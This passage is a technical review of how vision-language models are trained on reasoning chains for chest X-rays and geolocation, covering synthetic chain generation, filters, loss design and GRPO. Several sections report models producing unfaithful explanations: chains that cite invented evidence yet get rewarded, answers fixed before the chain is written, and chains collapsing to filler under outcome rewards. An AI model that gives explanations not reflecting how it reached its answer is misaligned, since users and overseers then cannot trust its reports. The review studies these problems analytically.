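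Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, combined extraction with justification on a much larger scale. For their model CheXOne, they gave the text-only language model Qwen3-32B a report, a question and the correct answer. They prompted it to write its reasoning while "pretending that the findings are directly observed" in the X-ray, and never to hint at the report. This yielded 4.5 million chains, about 20 for every study in MIMIC-CXR. They describe no filter for these chains, which they regard as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

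Hospital reports often compare a scan with an earlier one, and these comparisons carry over into the machine-written chains. One of CheXOne's training chains describes the heart as "unchanged", which makes sense only in comparison with an earlier scan. Senior radiologists later noticed that CheXOne's draft reports tended to include such comparisons even when the model had only one study. Fan and colleagues' chains have the same flaw. For NV-Reason-CXR, the rewriter was prompted to remove all references to earlier examinations.

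### Justifying a known answer

Many medical images come with a label but no report. *Lingshu* (2025) gave GPT-4o the question, the correct answer and the image, if there was one, and told it to reason step by step without relying on the answer or referring to it. A reader can see whether the resulting text refers to the answer, but can't tell from it whether GPT-4o relied on the answer.

*Think Before You Locate* (Dukre, Kolli and colleagues, 2026) presents MedChain, a dataset of 182,573 chains that explain where a finding is in a series of scans. The model that wrote the final version was given the scans and the correct bounding box. Its instructions were to compare the region with nearby alternatives, include one or two brief self-checks, and not mention that it had the box. Dukre and colleagues are unusually open about this, stating that each chain explains a known answer and doesn't record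 a search. The self-checks are therefore staged and could not have changed the answer.

Text that accompanies an image can keep the justification closer to the image. In *OpenMedReason*, Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) took figures from biomedical articles, along with their captions and the passages that discuss them. A language model wrote a question and answer for each figure, and a medical VLM then drafted a chain from the image, text, question and answer. GPT-5 mini removed unsupported claims and put each chain into a fixed order: the type of image, the visual evidence, its interpretation and the answer. The larger GPT-5 then discarded chains that were inconsistent with the source or didn't justify the answer.

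This is probably the most careful of the automatic methods, because a caption often describes the detail the figure is meant to show. But only 196,000 of the roughly 450,000 examples come from articles. The other 250,000 or so come from existing medical question sets, and GPT-5 mini wrote their chains. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues also note that published figures over-represent rare and instructive cases.

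### Geolocation without a report

Street photographs come with coordinates but usually no description of what they show. In *GRE Suite*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model work out the location from the image alone, using a list of clues that runs from architecture and signs to vegetation, terrain and vehicles. If the model's guess was close enough to the true coordinates, they kept its reasoning chain. Three annotators with a background in geography then corrected hallucinated details and inconsistent reasoning. The resulting dataset, GRE30K, has 20,000 of these chains and another 10,000 examples, including rejected chains, for training a model to judge whether an answer is right.

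One rejected chain shows how easily o3 generates support for a guess. The church is in New York City, but the chain places it in Long Beach, California, and describes the hedges and grass as typical of a Mediterranean-type coast. The distance check rejected the chain because the guessed location was wrong. If the church had been in Long Beach, the remark about the vegetation would have passed without anyone testing whether such hedges also grow in New York.

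Even accepted chains can give the wrong location. In one, o3 identifies New York from shop signs that contain the city's name, then places the scene in the wholesale district around Canal Street, about 3 km from the true coordinates. In another, it recognises a palace in Santander, Spain, and adds that the terrain matches the city's nautical charts. The prompt had told o3 to compare terrain with maps, and training on such sentences carries the same risk as training on the map comparisons in GeoRC.

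MP16-Reason, the dataset in *Recognition through Reasoning* (2025), covers more than street views. Several VLMs annotated it, including whether an image can be located at all. These annotations could prevent the most far-fetched chains, because a model asked to locate a photograph of a plain wall has to invent evidence. *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* (2026) warns that synthetic supervision often produces shallow or inconsistent reasoning. It instead uses chains that narrow the location from country to state to city. These chains avoid false descriptions, but they don't mention any visible details that a user could check in the photograph.

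| Chains | Number | What the writing model received | Checks on the chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myronenko and colleagues | About 100,000 | Report, expert examples | None described |
| Fan and colleagues | 59,000 for training | Report, question, answer | Match with the report |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 4.5 million | Report, question, answer | None described |
| Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, from articles | 196,000 | Image, article text, question, answer | GPT-5; an internist on 100 cases |
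| Dukre and colleagues | 182,573 | Images, question, correct box | Match with the box; an expert on 2,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20,000 | Image | Distance; three annotators |

### What the filters let through

The easiest filter to run compares the chain's final answer with the correct one. If the model that wrote the chain was given the answer, this tests little more than whether it followed instructions. Otherwise, some chains pass because the model guessed correctly. Suppose a model knows the answers to 500 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will guess about 125 correctly, so about a fifth of the 625 chains that pass will argue for an answer the model didn't know. Coordinates are much harder to guess, but a correct location doesn't guarantee that every step is true, as the Santander chain shows.

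Perception checks compare the text with the image. In *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, 2026), a VLM writes a caption before its reasoning and answer. One score compares the caption with any text that character-recognition software finds in the image, and another comes from FG-CLIP, a model that measures how well a sentence fits a picture. If the caption passes but the answer is wrong, the VLM reasons again with the caption as a guide, and the new chain is kept if it reaches the correct answer. If the caption fails, the example is left out of that round of training.

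This check removes some chains that reach the right answer from details that aren't in the image. But one similarity score covers the whole caption, so a caption with nine true details and one false one may still score well. The score also doesn't cover the reasoning that follows the caption. Sharma and colleagues worked with general subjects such as commonsense and natural science, and the same check probably couldn't tell a small pneumothorax from none.

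Questions should also be impossible to answer without their images. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues told the model that wrote their questions to make them unanswerable from text alone. When they replaced the images in their benchmark with blank ones, their trained model still answered 59% correctly, compared with 79% with the images. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, because the questions are multiple choice, but many questions evidently contain enough clues in the text, so a chain can cite the image even when the answer doesn't depend on it.

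Expert review can catch errors that automatic filters miss, depending on what the experts look for. For *MMedExpert-R1* (2026), an answer check followed by a manual check by medical professionals reduced 10,000 raw samples to 3,900, of which only 600 include images. The professionals checked whether each chain followed its assigned style of clinical reasoning, which doesn't establish that the chain matches a scan. In GRE30K, the annotators' corrections seem to have helped in one printed example, where they removed a mention of gently rolling terrain from the chain for an indoor photograph from Birmingham. But the corrected chain also surrounds the one decisive clue, a mug with a local street name, with remarks about "souvenir distribution patterns" that make it harder to follow.

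Most reviewers check only a sample of the chains. The expert who reviewed MedChain accepted 1,965 of 2,000 chains. The other 35 had correct boxes but errors in their reasoning, so the box filter could not have caught them. At the same rate, the full dataset would contain about 3,200 such chains. The internist who reviewed 100 OpenMedReason cases found no errors in the answers or the reasoning. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be around 3%, and an internist may miss mistakes that a pathologist would notice in a microscope image. Reviewing every chain would bring back the original problem, because checking each statement in a two-page rewrite against the X-ray might take a radiologist almost as long as recording a new case.

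## Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning chains

Most developers use their chains for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which a model learns to reproduce given target texts. They join each chain to its answer and train an existing VLM to predict the combined text token by token. The model learns mistaken chains as readily as correct ones, so SFT can't correct errors that the filters missed. Developers can still affect how useful the explanations are by choosing how much the answer counts in the loss, whether it comes before or after the chain, and how the model learns which part of the image a sentence refers to.

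### One loss with two parts

Let $I$ stand for the image and the question, $c$ for a chain of $m$ tokens and $a$ for an answer of $n$ tokens. The probability that the model writes both is

$$P(c, a \mid I) = P(c \mid I)\, P(a \mid I, c).$$

The first factor covers describing the image, and the second covers reaching an answer from the image and the description together. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum. Splitting each factor into tokens then gives the loss that Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write out for a single example:

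$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(c_t \mid I, c_{<t}) \; - \; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(a_k \mid I, c, a_{<k}).$$

During training, the model predicts each token from the target's earlier tokens, not its own. The answer part of the target therefore trains it only to draw conclusions from the expert's chain. After training, the model has to write the chain itself, and its mistakes carry over into the answer.

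Le-Duc and colleagues measured how much this matters for ExGra-Med, a medical VLM with 7 billion parameters that they trained on S-Chain. When the model wrote all four stages itself, it gave the right diagnosis for 60.4% of the test slices. When they supplied the doctors' boxes and descriptions, it reached 99%. Nearly all its errors therefore came from describing the slice rather than from getting from the description to a diagnosis. The 99% is surprisingly high for a disease that doctors diagnose mainly from clinical tests. The doctors' reading of a slice may have helped to determine its label, since slices of the same patient can have different labels in S-Chain.

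When a chain gives away the answer, the answer part of the loss soon falls to almost nothing, and the model then learns little about the image from it. The model has to learn to read images from the chain part, and only from words that it can't predict from the text so far. After "hippocampal", for instance, a model trained on S-Chain can probably predict "shrinkage" without using the scan.

### Three tokens in 153

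The two sums usually differ greatly in length. If the chain has 150 tokens and the answer has 3, the answer makes up 3/153 of the target, or about 2%. *Balanced Thinking* (Perek, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one set of synthetic chains, the average chain is 150 times as long as the average answer. At that ratio, the answer makes up about 0.7% of the tokens.

Tokens that the model already predicts well add little to the loss, so the chain's share of the loss differs somewhat from its share of the tokens. Suppose the 150 chain tokens have an average loss of 0.5, for a total of 75. If the model gives the first token of the right answer a probability of 0.05, that token adds a loss of 3. Learning the right answer would reduce the total from 78 to 75. The model could achieve the same reduction by raising the typical probability of a chain token from about 0.61 to 0.62, which it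 might do just by learning the expert's phrasing.

Equal weights are still a reasonable default. *VCORE* (2025) notes that they make the training gradient an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole data distribution, but it also warns that machine-written chains often contain hallucinated tokens, which count as much as any others. Equal weights dilute both the answer and the tokens that name a discriminative attribute, perhaps ten of the 150 in a geolocation chain. These attribute tokens matter most to someone who wants to check the prediction, but most remedies for the imbalance focus on the answer.

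Perek and colleagues average the loss within each part before adding the parts:

$$L = w_c \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \ell_t^{\,\text{chain}} \; + \; w_a \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell_k^{\,\text{answer}},$$

where each $\ell$ is the penalty for one token. With both weights at 1, each answer token in the example counts 50 times as much as a chain token. Perek and colleagues keep $w_a$ at 1 and gradually lower $w_c$ from 1 to 0.5, so by the end the ratio is 100. They also count the marker that closes the reasoning as part of the answer, which teaches the model to stop.

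They tried this on three VLMs and two sets of questions. The largest gain was on ScienceQA, where the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The other five gains ranged from 0.15 to 1.03 points, and half a point on ScienceQA is only ten of about 2,000 questions. Much of the improvement may have come from reaching an answer more often. The share of LLaVA's ScienceQA outputs that never reached one fell from 4.8% to 2.8%, nearly as large a change as the gain in accuracy.

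Another remedy is to train in two stages. In *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) first trained text-only models on the whole target, then computed the loss on the answer tokens alone, with the chain as context. The first stage was necessary because models trained only on answer tokens from the start were often more accurate but could fail to produce the required layout. One of them produced it for 59% of arithmetic problems, compared with nearly 100% after ordinary SFT. The two-stage models scored about 5% higher than ordinary SFT on a combined measure of accuracy and layout. That measure doesn't assess the content of the chain, and the second stage doesn't penalize errors in it.

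Developers can also mix in answer-only examples, so that the model learns to answer with or without a chain, depending on the prompt. *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (2024) reports averages over eight benchmarks:

| Training data | Accuracy when answering directly | Accuracy when writing a chain first |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, trained only on the output formats | 65.5 | 62.7 |
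| Chains | 69.7 | 73.2 |
| Chains and answer-only examples | 72.8 | 74.4 |

The mixture gave the best scores both when the model answered directly and when it wrote a chain first. The two scores differed by only 1.6 points, and direct answers did better on three of the benchmarks. So for most of these questions, the model apparently doesn't need the chain it shows the user.

A more radical option is to take the answer out of the text and have a separate head, a small output layer, pick it from the network's internal state. The head has its own loss, so the length of the chain no longer matters, but the answer then doesn't depend on the written chain at all. In *MedThink*, Gai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead trained two models, one to write the chain and another to answer from the image, the question and that chain. Accuracy rose by 1.5 and 1.2 points on two sets of medical questions and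 fell by 3.4 on another, compared with answer-only training. The answering model can still ignore the chain, because it also receives the image.

### Chain first or answer first

The same probability can be split the other way round:

$$P(c, a \mid I) = P(a \mid I)\, P(c \mid I, a).$$

This corresponds to a target that gives the answer first and then explains it. The order affects the answers because real models learn these probabilities imperfectly and usually write only one chain. A model that had learned them all perfectly would give each answer the same overall probability in either order.

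When a model generates its answer before its explanation, as in Park and colleagues' two-module model, the explanation can only justify that answer. Generating the reasoning chain first allows the evidence to influence the answer, but any hallucination in the chain can influence it too.

Small models often do better when they give the answer before the reasoning chain. Gai and colleagues trained a network with 223 million parameters on chains that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, wrote and physicians checked. On radiology questions, answer-only training gave 79.0% accuracy, chain-first training 73.9% and answer-first training 83.5%. The ranking was the same on their two other datasets, with smaller gaps. The radiology test has only 272 of these questions, so the 4.5-point gain over answer-only training is about 12 questions.

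Singh, Challagundla and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, found much the same for a 2-billion-parameter video model. They trained it on about 900 questions with explanations of at most 20 tokens. Training it to write the explanation before the answer biased it towards the last option, E. With the answer first, accuracy on questions about film clips reached 38.3%, compared with 36.3% for answer-only training and 30.3% before any training. When they replaced the explanations with unrelated text, accuracy fell to 28.0%.

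*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) examines whether small text models benefit from chains only because writing them allows more computation before the answer. Extra computation can't explain the gains here, because the model gives its answer before it writes any explanation. More likely, training the model to predict the explanation changed its internal representations in ways that also improved its answers. If so, a developer interested only in accuracy could train on explanations without showing them to anyone.

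A model can also settle on an answer before it writes the chain, even when the chain comes first in its output. Sinha and colleagues cut chains short after each token, added "Therefore the answer is", and measured the probability of the correct answer. On one question about a chart, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was already highly confident before the chain began, while the 7-billion-parameter version's confidence rose gradually. Smaller models generally settled earlier. Ordinary SFT on chains only partly reduced the problem, and often made the models rely more on the text and less on the image.

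Their remedy adds two penalties to the SFT loss. One grows when the tokens of the chain pay little attention to the image. The other discourages early commitment:

$$L_{\text{delay}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log\left(1 + \frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{\text{answer}}}\right),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the probability of the answer's first token at position $t$ of the chain, and $\pi_{\text{answer}}$ is its probability where the answer is due. Sinha and colleagues report higher accuracy than with ordinary SFT across six models and three benchmarks. But as the formula is written, it may not do what its name suggests. In the middle of a chain, the model is about to write the chain's next word, so the probability of "Ukraine" is tiny at most positions even if the model has already settled on Ukraine. The added prompt in their diagnostic test exposes this hidden commitment, but the penalty doesn't use that prompt.

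### A direct test of generation order

Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, kept the prompt, the output format and the training explanations fixed and changed only the order. They tested two VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-VL and the older LLaVA-1.5, on three datasets:

- A-OKVQA has questions that require everyday knowledge, such as what the number 30 on a cake means. Its 17,000 training examples have explanations written by people.
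- In e-SNLI-VE, the model decides whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. Qwen wrote new explanations for 100,000 training examples after being shown the correct labels.
- Winoground has pairs of images and captions in which the same words describe different relations. Liang and colleagues split its 400 items in half and turned each item into four two-way choices, which gave 800 examples for training and 800 for testing. Qwen wrote the explanations here too.

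Each model was fine-tuned on every example in both orders, and the losses for the two orders were added together. Liang and colleagues then compared accuracy between the two orders and measured how often a model gave the same answer in both, which they call consistency.

Each cell below gives the chain-first score, the answer-first score and, in brackets, the consistency, all as percentages. The e-SNLI-VE scores are F1, which combines what share of a label's cases the model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. The Winoground scores are averages over the four types of choice, and guessing would score 50%.

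| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, fine-tuned | LLaVA, before | LLaVA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, easy (1,075) | 86.2 / 87.8 (91.5) | 86.5 / 88.0 (92.2) | 76.7 / 76.0 (82.2) | 78.8 / 78.6 (90.5) |
| A-OKVQA, hard (70) | 80.0 / 75.7 (82.2) | 77.1 / 75.7 (84.3) | 65.7 / 75.7 (74.3) | 73.9 / 76.3 (90.0) |
| e-SNLI-VE, supports (5,217) | 81.3 / 81.7 (83.9) | 83.4 / 87.1 (88.2) | 63.3 / 67.2 (88.3) | 80.5 / 83.4 (89.3) |
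| e-SNLI-VE, open (3,799) | 55.1 / 54.1 (70.3) | 71.0 / 73.5 (86.3) | 14.2 / 11.4 (69.0) | 67.6 / 72.6 (75.5) |
| e-SNLI-VE, contradicts (5,720) | 79.2 / 52.1 (58.1) | 87.4 / 88.4 (93.5) | 62.4 / 75.6 (63.5) | 83.5 / 86.4 (92.4) |
| Winoground (800) | 71.3 / 72.1 (76.8) | 68.0 / 70.8 (78.3) | 37.1 / 46.7 (76.7) | 53.8 / 53.9 (59.9) |

The e-SNLI-VE results after fine-tuning are the most informative because that test is large. Answer-first scores 1 to 5 points higher for both models and on all three labels. Qwen seems to do better with chain-first on the hard A-OKVQA questions, but there are only 70 of them, and after fine-tuning chain-first leads by one question.

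Before fine-tuning, the order mattered much more, but its effect differed between models. On contradictions, Qwen scored 27 points higher with the chain first, while LLaVA scored 13 points lower. Some of this may reflect layout more than reasoning. With the chain first, the models more often broke the required format, for example by replying that none of the options applied, and the scoring program couldn't extract an answer. Fine-tuning removed most of these errors.

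Consistency between answers given before and after the reasoning chain is doubtful evidence of faithfulness. Liang and colleagues treat it as such evidence, arguing that the order should hardly change the answer if the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. But a model that ignores its chain would also give the same answer in both orders, and a model that depends on its chain might well change its answer when it has to answer first. For example, before fine-tuning, LLaVA's answers on Winoground items where the second image was correct agreed 98.7% of the time but were right 0.8% of the time, apparently because it kept choosing the first image. Fine-tuning reduced this bias, and LLaVA's average accuracy on Winoground rose while its consistency fell from 77% to 60%.

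An accurate model can also give an explanation that doesn't fit its answer. One photograph shows orange vehicles at an airport, and the expected answer is that they are for air traffic. After fine-tuning, LLaVA chose this answer and then explained that the vehicles were shuttles for passengers. A user who read the explanation would have reason to reject the correct answer.

Liang and colleagues also conclude that reliable chain-first reasoning needs larger models, but their two models are the same size. Qwen is newer and stronger, not larger, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of size. They also did no answer-only training, so the improvement after fine-tuning may come largely from the labels rather than the reasoning chains.

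### Telling the model where to look

The simplest way to include a region in SFT is to write its coordinates as text. In S-Chain, the target begins with the corners of each box, and the model learns them like any other tokens. This requires no change to the network, but the loss doesn't account for how far a predicted coordinate is from the correct one. If the correct coordinate is 200, the loss may be the same whether the model assigns high probability to 201 or to 900, although only 900 would mislead a reader.

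After this training, ExGra-Med's boxes had a mean overlap of 25.3% with the doctors' boxes. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so two boxes of equal size score 25% when 40% of each lies inside the other. Such a box would often be roughly in the right place, but it would be a poor guide to a structure as small as the hippocampus.

Le-Duc and colleagues also tried drawing the boxes on the image instead of giving their coordinates as text. To compare the two formats fairly, they supplied the doctors' boxes at test time. The model diagnosed 62% of slices correctly when it received the boxes as text and 73% when they were drawn on the image. With text, it often named anatomical structures but made little use of the coordinates. Because the 73% depends on being given a correct box, the result is more relevant to a tool in which a doctor marks a region and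 asks about it than to one that has to find the region itself.

| ExGra-Med on S-Chain | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model writes its own boxes and descriptions | 60.4% |
| Doctors' boxes supplied as text | 62% |
| Doctors' boxes drawn on the image | 73% |
| Trained with boxes from other images | 55.4% |
| Trained without boxes | 44.4% |

The last two rows show that accurate boxes matter, as Le-Duc and colleagues conclude. But most of the benefit can't come from knowing where the abnormality is in a particular slice, because boxes from other images gained 11 points over no boxes, and correct boxes gained only 5 more. The wrong boxes may have helped because they still fell on the structures that doctors usually inspect. Without boxes, the model did even worse than one trained on the diagnosis alone.

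A third approach adjusts the network's internal representations. Le-Duc and colleagues average the internal vectors of the description's tokens into one vector $c$, and compare it with the vectors $v$ of the image tokens. Their first added loss is

$$L_{\text{region}} = \max\left(0,\; \mu + \frac{1}{|\bar{R}|}\sum_{j \in \bar{R}} \cos(c, v_j) - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \cos(c, v_i)\right),$$

where $R$ is the set of image tokens inside the doctors' boxes, $\bar{R}$ is the set outside them, and $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The loss is zero once the description is closer to the inside than to the outside by at least the margin $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 0.2 and the average similarities are 0.5 inside and 0.4 outside, the loss is 0.1, and training pulls the description towards the boxed region.

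The second added loss compares descriptions with each other:

$$L_{\text{disease}} = -\sum_{a} \frac{1}{|P(a)|} \sum_{p \in P(a)} \log \frac{\exp(c_a \cdot c_p / \tau)}{\sum_{b \neq a} \exp(c_a \cdot c_b / \tau)}.$$

Here $a$ indexes the examples in a training batch, $P(a)$ is the set of other examples in the batch with the same diagnosis as $a$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near from distant vectors. The loss falls when descriptions of the same diagnosis have similar vectors and descriptions of different diagnoses have dissimilar ones.

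Together, the two losses raised accuracy from 60.4% to 62.5%, a gain that Le-Duc and colleagues call modest. It amounts to about 32 of the 1,542 test slices. Those slices come from only nine patients, about 170 each, so better results on a single patient could explain the gain. The disease loss could also have raised accuracy without tying any sentence to the image. Because $c$ is an average over the whole description, the region loss can't link "hippocampal shrinkage" to one box and "sulcal widening" to another, and those are the links a reader would want to check.

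### Learning from eye movements

Eye tracking records where an expert looked, without the expert having to explain anything. Several groups have used it to train models for chest X-rays. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses radiologists' gaze to steer a model's attention towards regions that matter for the diagnosis. *Eyes on the Image* (Riju, 2025) reports that adding gaze to training improved disease detection, although the correlation between the model's focus and the radiologists' gaze reached only 0.306.

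GazeX, a VLM with 2 billion parameters, goes furthest in treating gaze as a record of reasoning. Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, trained it on REFLACX, a public dataset in which five radiologists dictated their findings while a device recorded their gaze 1,000 times a second. It has 3,032 recordings of 2,616 X-rays. Lee and colleagues turned the recordings into more than 30,000 key frames as follows:

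1. For each abnormality that a radiologist mentioned, they took the fixations (points where the eye rested) from the preceding 2.5 seconds, the usual delay between looking and speaking.
2. They turned each fixation into a blurred spot and added the spots up to form a heatmap.
3. An algorithm grouped the heatmap into clusters. Each cluster received a centre and a box around its brightest fifth.
4. They laid the clusters over the X-ray one at a time, in the order of viewing, and added a last frame with all of them. A finding with three clusters thus became a four-frame video.

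GazeX learned three tasks from this material: predicting the clusters, centres and boxes from a finding given in words, matching the videos with findings and whole reports, and putting shuffled frames back in order.

After training, the horizontal and vertical positions of the model's predicted centres had correlations of about 0.63 with the radiologists'. Its base model, Qwen2-VL, reached 0.44 and 0.37 after fine-tuning on the gaze boxes alone. Radiologists look at X-rays differently, so a perfect match isn't possible. The preprint, *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), reports average correlations of 0.55 and 0.58 between radiologists' gaze paths, although these compare whole paths rather than cluster centres.

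GazeX also answered 65.1% of questions about X-rays correctly, the best result among the models that Lee and colleagues compared. It missed 27% of the findings that most of the radiologists reported, while individual radiologists missed an average of 20%. GazeX therefore missed about a third more, though Lee and colleagues call the results comparable. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because each radiologist's own reports helped determine which findings counted.

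Removing any of the three tasks made the results worse, and removing the videos or the reordering hurt most. The order of viewing therefore seems to add something that boxes don't. But these ablations remove gaze training without replacing it with an equal amount of training on incorrect gaze data. Training on another patient's gaze, as Le-Duc and colleagues did with boxes, would show how much of the gain depends on where the radiologist looked in that particular X-ray.

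Gaze could also show whether a radiologist inspected a region that the report doesn't mention. Lee and colleagues say that GazeX encourages a complete inspection for this reason, but their first step keeps only the gaze that precedes the mention of an abnormality. If a radiologist checked the ribs, found nothing and didn't mention them, that check would mostly be missing from the training data.

Lee and colleagues describe the predicted gaze paths and boxes as verifiable evidence that doctors can audit, but they haven't tested this with doctors. They leave the effects on missed findings, false alarms and reporting time to future reader studies. A box beside "left basilar opacity" shows a doctor where to look, which makes the finding easier to check. The gaze path is harder to interpret. It predicts how a radiologist would have inspected the X-ray, but a doctor could easily mistake it for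 a record of how GazeX reached its finding.

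## Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning needs a finished chain for every image, and most available chains are machine-written and contain errors. Labels are more plentiful. Myronenko and colleagues had 100,000 rewritten reports but disease labels for all of the roughly 227,000 studies in MIMIC-CXR. Many projects therefore use chains only to teach a model the form of an explanation, then switch to reinforcement learning. The model writes its own chains and answers, a program gives each output a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this also exposes the model to its own mistakes.

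The simplest reward depends only on the final answer. Such an outcome reward needs no expert, but it leaves the chain unscored.

### GRPO, step by step

Most of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares outputs for the same image with each other:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ outputs for one image and question. It picks tokens with some randomness, so the outputs differ.
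2. A program gives each output a reward $r_i$.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward $\mu$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives the output's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

4. Training raises the probability of every token in outputs with a positive advantage, and lowers it in outputs with a negative one.

Suppose a model writes four outputs for the Ukrainian roadside described earlier, and two of them name the right country. If the reward is 1 for the right country and 0 otherwise, the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards are both 0.5.

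| Answer | Evidence in the chain | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Concrete poles, which are in the image | 1 | +1 |
| Ukraine | A map search that never took place | 1 | +1 |
| Russia | Concrete poles, which are in the image | 0 | −1 |
| Poland | Birches, which are not in the image | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces both correct outputs equally, although one of them cites an invented search. The third output describes the poles accurately, but training makes that description less likely because the answer was wrong. Over many images, training should favour true details if they lead to the right country more often than invented ones do. But if the model recognises the country anyway, an invented detail doesn't lower the reward.

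If all four outputs are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the image. For CheXOne, Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the model on each question eight times before training and kept the 20% of questions whose rewards varied most. Training took about 1,300 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 6,500 for the full set. Rewards also vary widely when the model guesses at random on a yes-or-no question, so the filter may favour such questions.

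GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. Myronenko and colleagues set it to zero for NV-Reason-CXR because the starting chains were noisy and they cared more about correct findings than about style. Without the penalty, training can remove bad habits the model learned from the synthetic chains, but it can also remove good ones.

### Outcome rewards for chest X-rays

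NV-Reason-CXR's answer is a list drawn from 14 labels. Its main reward is the overlap between the predicted list $\hat{z}$ and the correct list $z$:

$$r_{\text{list}} = \frac{|\hat{z} \cap z|}{|\hat{z} \cup z|}.$$

If the correct list is effusion, enlarged heart and support device, and the model lists effusion, enlarged heart and pneumothorax, the lists share two of four distinct labels, so the reward is 0.5. An output in the wrong format gets 0.

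With these rewards alone, the model soon stopped reasoning once the list was right, and skipped the airways, bones and other normal regions. Myronenko and colleagues added a penalty for chains of fewer than 400 tokens, which grows linearly to −1 as the length approaches zero. A perfect list after 200 tokens then earns 0.5, the same as a half-right list after 400. The penalty restores the chains to the length of a systematic search, but the model can avoid it by writing "ribs normal" without checking the ribs.

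The table gives F1 scores averaged over the 14 labels, on 518 X-rays from a different hospital's collection. The untrained base model scored 33.0.

| Synthetic chains used for SFT | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 42.2 | 59.7 |
| 100,000 | 49.7 | 60.0 |

GRPO almost eliminated the advantage of fine-tuning on four times as many chains. It also used more than twice as many cases as the larger SFT run and went through them ten times rather than twice, so the method itself may not account for all of the improvement. The gains were uneven. When GRPO followed the larger SFT run, the score for pneumonia rose from 14.8 to 44.4, while the score for fractures fell from 28.6 to 20.0. A rare finding contributes little to the average reward, and Myronenko and colleagues gave all labels equal weight. The evaluation did not score the reasoning.

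CheXOne has a separate reward for each kind of task, plus 1 for the correct format:

- For multiple-choice questions, the reward is 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise.
- For reports, it comes from RadCliQ, an automatic comparison with the reference report that correlates well with radiologists' preferences.
- For localisation, it is the overlap between the predicted and the correct bounding box.

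When a question asks for a box, the localisation reward checks something a reader could look for, but it doesn't check the regions that CheXOne mentions while answering other questions.

On ReXVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 89.2% to 96.2%, removing about two thirds of the errors. Zhang and colleagues also credit this stage with better reasoning, but they compare the two stages only on answer accuracy. The finished model still scored 94.7% when it answered without a reasoning chain. The model therefore doesn't need the chain to answer most of these questions, and rewarding correct final answers does little to keep the chain accurate.

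### What outcome rewards do to reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how reasoning chains change during this kind of training. They studied four text-only language models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The tasks were 40 types of puzzle from the ReasoningGym collection, such as rotating a matrix, solving a small sudoku or finding a point in a triangle. For each task, they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples with a reward for the answer.

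Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), captures how much the model's answer depends on its chain. Yu and colleagues cut the chain after each token $k$, much as Sinha and colleagues did, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer the model originally gave. With $p_T$ as the probability after the whole chain of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

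where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A model that is already 90% sure before it starts writing, and stays there, has a CIR of 0. CIR is high if the model becomes sure only near the end.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the chain contains enough for someone else to reach an answer. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. They call this a permissive test, since a chain can pass with steps missing. Under their formula as written, two replies of "no answer found" would also count as agreement.

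The main results are for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model had largely settled on its answer before writing the chain. Chains for matrix puzzles shrank to general plans with no intermediate matrices. The Llama model's chain for one number puzzle became the words "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's description of the format.

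Yu and colleagues then trained models to answer without a reasoning chain. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as those trained to reason, averaging 5 percentage points better. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason did 18 points better. This suggests the useless chains come mainly from tasks the model can learn to solve without them.

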